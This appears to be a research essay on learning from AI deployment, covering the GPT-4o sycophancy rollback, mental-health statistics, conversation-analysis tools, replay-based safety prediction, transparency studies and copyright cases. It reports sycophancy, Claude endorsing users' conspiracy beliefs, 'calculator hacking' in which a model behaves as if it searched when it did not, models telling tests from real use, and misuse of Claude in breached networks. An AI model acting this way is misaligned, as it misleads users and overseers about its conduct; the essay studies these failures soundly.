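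Public use exposed the fault quickly, and OpenAI made specific changes in response. This is good evidence that iterative deployment can work, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had to release the update to learn this, because the Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-wrote the 2022 lessons, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

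OpenAI's A/B test was itself a small staged release, and its result was misleading. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a test a hundred times larger would probably have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

### Users in distress

After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much of even a year earlier. In October 2025, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress or attachment, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

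| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million users a week, roughly ChatGPT's size at the time, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000.

These estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that any system sensitive enough to find such rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 500 of every million users have symptoms of psychosis, and that a detector finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. The estimated rate would be 0.14%, nearly three times the true one, and most of the people flagged would not have symptoms.

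OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, and it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. More than 170 clinicians helped it define good answers and judge the results, and it retrained GPT-5 to recognise distress and direct people to help. It had already begun sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It was also adjusting its filters after finding that they sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

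On difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the new GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. On suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. These comparisons probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's scores.

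The clinicians' ratings are better evidence. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings still measure only what the model wrote, and nobody has shown from these figures how many users were better off.

The figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT causes distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts or psychosis without ever using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already ill. Researchers would need a comparison group to separate these explanations. OpenAI could choose at random who gets a new version first, then compare those users over time with users still on the old version. That would show whether the new version was worse than the old one, but not whether people would be better off using neither.

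### Studying conversations in bulk

Developers can't read millions of private conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations without having people read them. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The tool groups similar summaries, and the model then writes a description of each group. For general research, analysts see only these descriptions, and the tool discards groups that come from too few accounts.

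Anthropic's safety staff use a version with fewer privacy barriers so they can trace a suspicious group to its accounts. They found a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, so checking conversations one at a time would have missed the network. Anthropic banned the accounts. It also found that its filters were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

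The tool identifies patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, which is a serious limitation. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove a behaviour is absent, and that it covers what people type but not what they do afterwards.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used the same method to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to think they were the target of a conspiracy. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with the same severe potential.

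Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development. A developer that tested a new model mainly with programmers would therefore see very little of this problem.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure and suggests that a trial based on user ratings could mislead other developers too. Sharma and colleagues note that 2023 research had already found that human feedback can encourage sycophancy.

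The study can't show how much harm followed. The researchers think they undercounted actual harm, because some users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written, but others may have had regrets and never mentioned them. Worrying conversations also became more common in user feedback during 2025, particularly after May. New Claude models came out that month, but the kind of person who sends feedback may also have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the increase to any particular model.

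### Threat reports

Developers also publish reports on people they catch misusing their models. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two of the signs that threat analysts typically use to judge how dangerous an attacker is, technical skill and the number of techniques used, were weak guides. The most dangerous attackers stood out because they used Claude inside networks they had already broken into, and the worst of them had built software that let Claude carry out many steps alone.

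Anthropic updated its detection systems to look for this behaviour. It could hardly have learned the same thing from a small group of testers, because developers that vet their first users try to keep such attackers out.

The trend in the report is less certain. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so a change in which cases Anthropic documented well could move the percentage even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

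Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and influence operations. The company chose them because they were notable or new and says they aren't typical. Only one case, which involved illicit distillation, used its Fable or Mythos-class models. That is encouraging, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of this period, and the report can't include attackers Anthropic didn't detect.

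No single developer sees a whole malicious operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages. A company may see someone translate a harmless-looking paragraph without knowing that it is part of a fraud.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to learn from real use before releasing a model. The company takes past conversations, removes the old model's last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. A grading model then checks the new answers for unwanted behaviour. If 10 out of 100,000 answers show such behaviour, OpenAI expects roughly that rate after release and can later check whether the prediction was right.

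In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether replaying conversations could predict a model's behaviour before release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only content that its rules forbid, such as sexual material. On those categories, the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the replay was right 92% of the time.

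The replay also avoids a common problem with safety tests, which is that models can often tell them apart from real use. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of the replayed conversations as tests, nearly the same share as for real conversations, but it classified almost all the traditional tests correctly.

The exact predictions were less impressive. Half were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well on average. The replay was more useful for behaviours that changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

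The researchers' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the real product, and say they have since fixed the difference most likely to have caused it.

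The method weakens the claim that developers can learn certain things only by releasing a model. Sycophancy, for example, was common enough in the GPT-4o update that a replay would probably have contained many examples, although OpenAI would still have had to look for them. But a replay depends on conversations from earlier releases, and it produces only one answer at a time, so it can't show how a user would react. The main study also left out business customers, the API and OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has tried the method on its staff's coding sessions, using another model to imitate the agent's tools.

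### What a small group could have taught

Whether a small staged release can reveal a fault depends partly on arithmetic. If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that n conversations contain at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. The rates that OpenAI and Anthropic report therefore imply how large a group they would have needed:

| What the developer found | Reported rate | Needed for a 95% chance of one case |
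|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% of weekly users | 2,000 users for a week |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 4,300 users for a week |
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% of conversations | 3,900 conversations |
| Calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 | 0.035% of answers | 8,500 answers |

All of these problems would probably have occurred within a week or so in a trial with 5,000 ordinary users. OpenAI could have discovered that some users were in crisis without hundreds of millions of them, as long as the trial group resembled the public and someone was looking for signs of distress.

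Finding one case takes far fewer users than measuring an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, that a new version had halved a rate of 0.15%, a developer would need about 31,000 users in each of two groups. That is still under 0.01% of ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI learned the lesson about long answers by testing longer texts with a few customers. The medical spam would have been harder to discover this way, because spammers come when access is open and cheap. A trial that admits only approved customers will attract few of them, however large it is.

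Some lessons depend more on how long people use a model than on how many people use it. A user may take months to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and OpenAI has had to improve its safeguards for long conversations in particular. Ten thousand people trying a model for an afternoon would reveal little about either problem. But a small group couldn't have shown OpenAI how quickly the public was turning to ChatGPT for personal advice, because that was a change in society rather than a fault in one model.

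Small trials and replays can't reliably catch very rare disasters. A developer would need 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If such a failure could kill people, the developer has to find it by deliberately attacking the model, before it happens to a user.

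### Who holds the evidence and who pays for it

Almost everything the public knows about these lessons comes from the companies that sell the models. They store the conversations, define the categories, run the graders and decide what to publish. Privacy is a good reason not to release people's chats, but outsiders can't check the results without them. A company could publish the problems it fixed and leave out those it didn't.

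In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge that the most informative evidence is often available only to developers. They tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's private data.

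Outsiders can use WildChat conversations for a rough check on chatbots, but this works much less well for agents because those conversations are mostly short. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents as for other kinds. Outsiders are therefore least able to check agents, which caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

Users are harmed by the failures that developers learn from, usually without knowing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the GPT-4o update came out. The company hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People who never chose to use AI can also be harmed, such as the victims of a fraud that a developer detects only after it has begun.

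Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). "Reckless" is too strong for the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI tested it and withdrew it within days. But a medical trial would have required participants' consent, and a volunteer trial like the one OpenAI planned afterwards would have come closer to that standard.

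### The burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of OpenAI's 2025 page but denied that the caution over GPT-2 had anything to do with expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was first author on the 2022 lessons, so his criticism can't easily be dismissed as opposition to learning from use.

He was more worried that the new account would make past caution look foolish. People who want to delay a release might then have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Nolan quotes him calling this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Such evidence often doesn't exist before a release, especially if the developer believes that only the release can provide it, so knowing less about a model would make it easier to justify releasing it.

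Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's future systems could differ greatly from their predecessors. OpenAI partly concedes this on its page, which describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, tested worse than its predecessor.

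The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, published a more basic criticism in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's views and not those of the whole institute. The author argues that learning by trial makes no sense if the trial might kill everyone. In the author's view, science doesn't oblige anybody to run such an experiment, and a company that thinks its product could cause extinction should have to show that it won't.

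The author also points out that steady progress can be fast. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. Developers might not have time to learn from each step, even if they see it coming.

OpenAI could fix GPT-4o by rolling it back because it noticed the fault within days, still controlled the model, and had a safe version to restore. Trial and error depends on these conditions. Similarly, in mathematical models of release timing, the case for early use is much stronger when the developer can reverse it. MIRI's argument therefore gives developers little reason to avoid learning from users about sycophancy or spam, but a strong reason not to rely on the same method for a system that could escape their control.

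OpenAI acknowledges on its page that its policy has limits. The risks of a future model may outweigh its benefits, in which case the company says it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users or release only tools the model had created. OpenAI did restrict or cancel some releases in 2026. However, the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a secure setting can fail.

OpenAI's best reply to its critics is that society needs time to adapt. If developers kept their models secret for five years and then released the latest one, schools, banks and courts would have to deal with all the changes at once. With regular releases, people can learn what AI does badly and make rules while the systems are still fairly weak. OpenAI is assuming that development will continue in any case. A critic writing for MIRI rejects that assumption and wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence,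 so the two sides disagree more about what to build than about when to release it.

Even if development continues, people's need to adapt is a reason to release models in small steps, not to release them early. A developer could delay every release by six months without changing the size of the steps. If it also told the public what was coming, people would have six more months to prepare.

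## Which harms release documents cover and which they omit

Critics say AI developers' safety statements leave out copyright, bias and environmental impact. Researchers have scored hundreds of documents, and the claim is well supported for environmental impact and training data, but less so for bias.

### OpenAI's April 2023 post

OpenAI's post about its six months of work on GPT-4 has separate sections on protecting children, respecting privacy and improving factual accuracy. It covers age limits, a tool that detects known child abuse images when users upload them, and efforts to remove personal information from training data "where feasible".

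The document never mentions copyright, bias or the environment. OpenAI wrote that its training data included some "licensed content", but didn't say whether it had permission to use the rest. It also wrote that it didn't allow people to generate hateful material, but a model that refuses to write insults may still favour men when it ranks job applicants. OpenAI knew about the problem of bias, since it had tested GPT-2 for it in 2019.

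The post's subjects closely match the news of the time. Mashable's *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* (2023) called the post a "whack-a-mole response" to recent controversies. Italy had banned ChatGPT, a bug had exposed users' messages, and OpenAI faced a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about misinformation and risks to children. Silicon Republic also reports a Canadian data investigation and false accusations made by the chatbot. OpenAI seems to have written about the subjects on which it faced the most pressure, so the post is a poor guide to everything it was working on.

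Mashable complained that OpenAI's post offered "boilerplate platitudes" and little detail on how the company would reduce risks or enforce its policies. That is slightly harsh, because the post gave two test results for GPT-4, though it didn't explain how OpenAI had obtained them.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" argument

The critics' argument predates the post and is broader. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, whose authors objected to the letter three days later.

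Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored harm companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege".

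Their statement doesn't mention the environment, but their 2021 paper does. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, they argued that training large models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people most likely to suffer from the emissions are the least likely to benefit from the models.

Gebru and her co-authors wanted laws that would make developers document and disclose their training data and the design of their models. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI had just cited competition and safety in its GPT-4 paper as reasons to withhold the model's size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how the company had put together the data. Outsiders would need these facts to assess copyright and environmental harms. Details of a model's design might help someone build a dangerous copy. Electricity costs seem less useful to an attacker, though a competitor might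 learn something from them.

### What 186 release reports contained

A single blog post can't show what developers generally leave out. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that more than 50 developers had published with their models between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025. They also collected 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. Volunteers with a background in AI research scored the reports on seven subjects, using a scale from 0 to 3:

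- 0 means that the report contains nothing on the subject.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2 means a concrete result with little explanation of the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

When two volunteers scored the same item independently, they agreed exactly 85% of the time.

For each subject, the table gives the share of release reports that omit it. The last column gives the average score of the reports that cover it, calculated from the study's quarterly averages.

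| Subject | Reports with nothing | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 2.1 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 2.0 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.6 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.6 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 1.2 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 1.5 |

Two thirds of the reports contained nothing on bias, but those that covered it usually gave actual results. On environmental costs, 41% of the reports scored above zero, but many of these may not have given any figure for energy or emissions. A developer could score 1 by naming its chips and the training time, from which a reader might estimate the energy used.

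Among the study's seven subjects, copyright comes up only under privacy, which includes the unauthorised reproduction of copyrighted material. A developer could get full marks for privacy without mentioning copyright. Even a good test of whether a model repeats passages from books wouldn't show whether the developer had permission to train on them. The study therefore can't settle the critics' claim about copyright.

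### Differences between developers

Developers vary a great deal, as their average scores show:

| Developer | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
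| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Anthropic reported nothing about environmental impact in any of its nine releases, and OpenAI did little better. Meta scored 2.75, which shows that a large company can report this impact in detail.

The critics' claim is weaker on bias. OpenAI scored higher on bias than on sensitive content, so its April 2023 post gives a misleading impression of its documents as a whole. Even so, many of its reports may not cover bias at all. The 17 reports earned about 25 points for bias in total, which could come from eight thorough reports and one vague mention, with nothing in the other eight.

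### Reporting over time

Reporting on the environment has become much rarer. Its average score, again calculated from the quarterly figures, was 1.7 in 2022, about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The average score for bias fell from 0.9 in 2022 and 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 2025.

Part of the decline may come from a change in who was releasing models. Universities and nonprofits tend to report more on the environment, and they could have a large effect on the 2022 results, which cover only 17 models. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. For example, Meta reported in detail on bias in its early language models, but only vaguely in its most recent release. The decline in bias reporting may be temporary, since the average rose to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study. However, that quarter had only 11 models, so the rise may not last.

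The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said that bias got reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Several also gave a practical reason, which was that good tests for many of these harms don't exist.

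If a release document omits a harm because no good test exists, delaying the release won't help unless someone develops one. If the company has results but prefers not to publish them, the public needs a disclosure rule more than a delay.

### What outsiders can fill in

Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. This gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because a release report got a zero for every subject it left out, while a university paper on bias lost no points for leaving out electricity. When developers' release reports did cover bias, they averaged 2.1, so the main problem is how often they leave bias out.

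Outsiders can learn a lot about a model's bias because anyone with access can test it for stereotypes. The dataset includes 465 outside evaluations of bias and 1,388 of sensitive content, but only 154 of environmental impact and none of data workers' working conditions. Evaluating the last two requires facts that only the developer or its suppliers have. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code, which researchers need to work out how clean its electricity is.

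Restricting a release makes this kind of outside testing harder. Outsiders also prefer to test well-known models, so a little-known model may not be tested this way even after an open release.

### Training data and energy

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers some of what the study of release reports leaves out. It scores 13 companies on 100 items that they either disclose or don't, including where they got their training data and how much energy they used. Anthropic and OpenAI show the same pattern:

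| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 8% | 31% |
| Size and contents of the data | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing, energy, emissions and water | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 37% |

Both companies disclosed much more than average about risks and safeguards, but nothing about the size of their training data or their energy use. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim, because it shows that the companies were selective rather than secretive about everything.

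Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact. They could have earned credit by saying that a supplier had the figures and naming it, but none did. Meta was the only American technology giant to publish anything. It estimated that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tonnes of emissions, about as much as powering 268 American homes for a year, and reported a net figure of zero because it matches its electricity use with clean energy. Some companies publish the impact of an average query, but this doesn't cover training, and nobody can calculate the total without knowing the number of queries.

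Companies were most secretive about training data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has widely reported that other companies have licensing deals. The index suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, since listing sources may give plaintiffs evidence. IBM still scored 95 out of 100. It sells mainly to businesses, and the index found such companies consistently more open than those that sell to consumers.

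Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so the drop in score doesn't measure the change in disclosure. AI21 Labs published its energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a better sign of growing secrecy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

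### Published research

Developers' research papers could in principle make up for release documents that lack detail. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked at 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

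The companies increasingly studied how to train and test models before release, while their attention to bias declined. Only 4% of their papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that included copyright, misinformation, persuasion, and medical and financial uses. The universities' share was 6%, so commercial motives can't fully explain why so few papers covered these subjects.

The study is weak evidence about releases in particular, because Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards. If a company tested a model for bias and published the results only in its system card, they wouldn't have counted that work. They also found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss a paper that discusses copyright only in its main text. Still, their results make it less likely that the companies published a large body of work on these harms that the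 other two studies overlooked.

### How frameworks and laws narrow the subject

Safety frameworks are designed to address catastrophic risks, so their scope is narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

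A framework for catastrophic risks can reasonably leave out copyright, but one that covers only a fixed list of risks may miss some catastrophic ones too. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because they concentrated on listed risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

New laws have reinforced the list. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework names the same four risks that the EU code's safety chapter singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

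The law also gives companies a reason not to cover more harms. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, so each added promise brings some legal risk, while leaving a subject out may bring none.

The EU code covers copyright in a separate chapter. Companies that sign it promise to have a copyright policy, respect machine-readable opt-outs when they collect material from websites, reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output, and accept complaints from rights holders. Under the transparency chapter, they also promise to record how much energy they used to train a model. That record is for the authorities, who can request it, so a company can comply without disclosing its energy use to the public.

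### Do other documents cover the rest?

Developers can argue that one document shouldn't be expected to cover every harm. OpenAI made a version of this argument in an April 2025 report published by the OECD (2025). It said that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks certain severe risks, that its safety teams also study other risks and harmful content, and that it has a wider process for classifying risks.

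This reply is fair to anyone who looks only at the framework. But OpenAI's 2025 page on safety and alignment defines safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which is broad enough to include copyright and emissions. OpenAI therefore can't easily argue that they have nothing to do with safety, and can only argue that another document deals with them.

Many of OpenAI's release reports cover bias, but in 2025 the company scored zero in the transparency index for both energy and the contents of its training data. The index covered more than release documents. OpenAI submitted its own report, could respond to its scores, and could have cited anything it had published. Anthropic didn't submit a report, so the researchers searched its public documents by hand and with an AI agent, then sent the company the results to correct.

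Both studies ended in 2025, so they can't show whether the much longer system cards of 2026 have filled these gaps.

### What a count can prove

Counting documents measures what developers told the public, which may differ from what they did. A company that ran 20 tests for bias and published none would score 0 in the study of release reports, while one that ran a single poor test and explained it well would score 3. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether developers reported on a subject, not the quality of the tests. Stelling and her co-authors warn that a company's written commitments may not match its practice.

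The interviewee's admission of playing down bias suggests that some companies do more than they report. Others may do less than their reports imply, because a company can fill many pages with tests of harms that it already knows its model handles well. A longer document is therefore not necessarily evidence of more work. A developer might also delay a release by three months to fix a bias problem and not mention that work in its system card.

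Leaving a harm out of release documents matters more when outsiders can't investigate it themselves. They can test a model for bias once they have access to it, but only the developer can supply a reliable figure for the energy used in training or a full list of the books in the training data. Gebru and her co-authors asked for disclosure, so even a thorough internal study of either subject wouldn't meet their demand unless the developer published it.

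## Whether staging can reduce copyright, bias and environmental harms

Whether staged release can reduce a harm depends on when the harm happens. Developers copy books and use electricity while training a model, before they decide whether to release it. Models also pick up biases in training, but these mostly affect people once the model is in use, so developers still have time to correct them. Staged release can therefore do much more to reduce harm from bias than to reduce unlicensed copying or the energy used in training.

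### Copying for training

A developer may copy protected works to train a model. Once the model is in use, a chatbot may copy an article it fetches to answer a user's question, and the model may produce something very close to an existing work. Delaying release can postpone only these later kinds of copying, and it gives the developer time to build filters.

Delaying Claude's release won Anthropic much credit for restraint, but it did not help the authors who sued the company over copying that happened before release. According to a June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup, Anthropic downloaded at least five million pirated books from one online library in June 2021 and at least two million from another in July 2022. By Anthropic's own dates, it had already trained the first Claude by the time of the second download, and it released Claude in March 2023.

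Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, and a court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 books and sets the payment at about $3,000 a book before costs and fees. That is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. The legal maximum of $150,000 a book would have come to about $72 billion for the whole list.

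The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of these books. They kept any claims over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. A longer delay before release could have affected only the claims over output.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest ever recovery in a copyright infringement suit and reports several appeals. Final approval came five years after the first download, so a lawsuit is a slow remedy too. But the suit got authors an offer of money, which delaying the launch could not have done.

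### Where the main cases stand

American cases mostly depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other things. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised the main rulings in July, and two other cases have progressed since then.

| Case | Position on training | State of the case |
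|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training was fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | Settled, with appeals against the settlement |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Such training is usually not fair use, but Meta won because the authors argued their case badly | Trial due on other issues as of July 2026 |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal on 29 September 2026 |
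| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | No ruling yet | Awaiting a decision as of 2 November 2026 |
| Like Company v. Google | A court adviser considers that training involves copying | Adviser's opinion published on 3 November 2026 |

The Ross case shows why controlling a model's output may not be enough. Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine that answered questions only with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos using thousands of headnotes, an editor's short summaries of legal points, from Thomson Reuters' rival service, Westlaw. Ross's users saw none of these headnotes, so an output filter would have had nothing to block. The appeals court still found that the copying was not fair use (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.*, Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

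But releasing the search engine did cause commercial harm. The court's reasoning relied on the fact that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Delaying the release would have postponed that harm, although Ross would already have copied the headnotes.

The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it wrote no new text. Lawyers still expect developers and publishers to argue over the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

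The New York Times case will test the fair use question for chatbots. The publishers involved are asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). News organisations have asked the judge not to find fair use, and say the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

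Several of the briefs in that case dispute "market dilution", the argument that a large volume of AI-written text can shrink the market for human writing even if no single answer copies anything. If courts accept this argument, a delay would have some value to writers, because dilution grows with use. It would give them time but would not reduce the eventual volume of AI-written text.

### Copying while a chatbot is in use

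Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of articles from the publisher's news sites. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Gemini May Break Press Copyright Rules* (2026) describes this as the first generative AI case to reach the European Union's top court. One of the court's Advocates General has given the judges a non-binding opinion.

Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, deals with training and chatbot answers separately. He finds that training involves copying protected works, then considers whether an EU exception for text and data mining permits this copying. When Gemini answers by retrieving a news article and writing a reply based on it, it may create temporary technical copies of the article, which the law may permit depending on the circumstances.

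Under the opinion described in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a chatbot can breach press publishers' rights in two ways. Its answer may be so close to the article that readers can skip the original, or its operator may scrape past a paywall. Facts remain free for anyone to use.

Google controls which pages Gemini fetches and how closely its answers follow them, so it can change both after release. A developer could also test these choices on a small group first. For a few hundred news questions, it could compare each answer with its source article and count how many follow the wording too closely.

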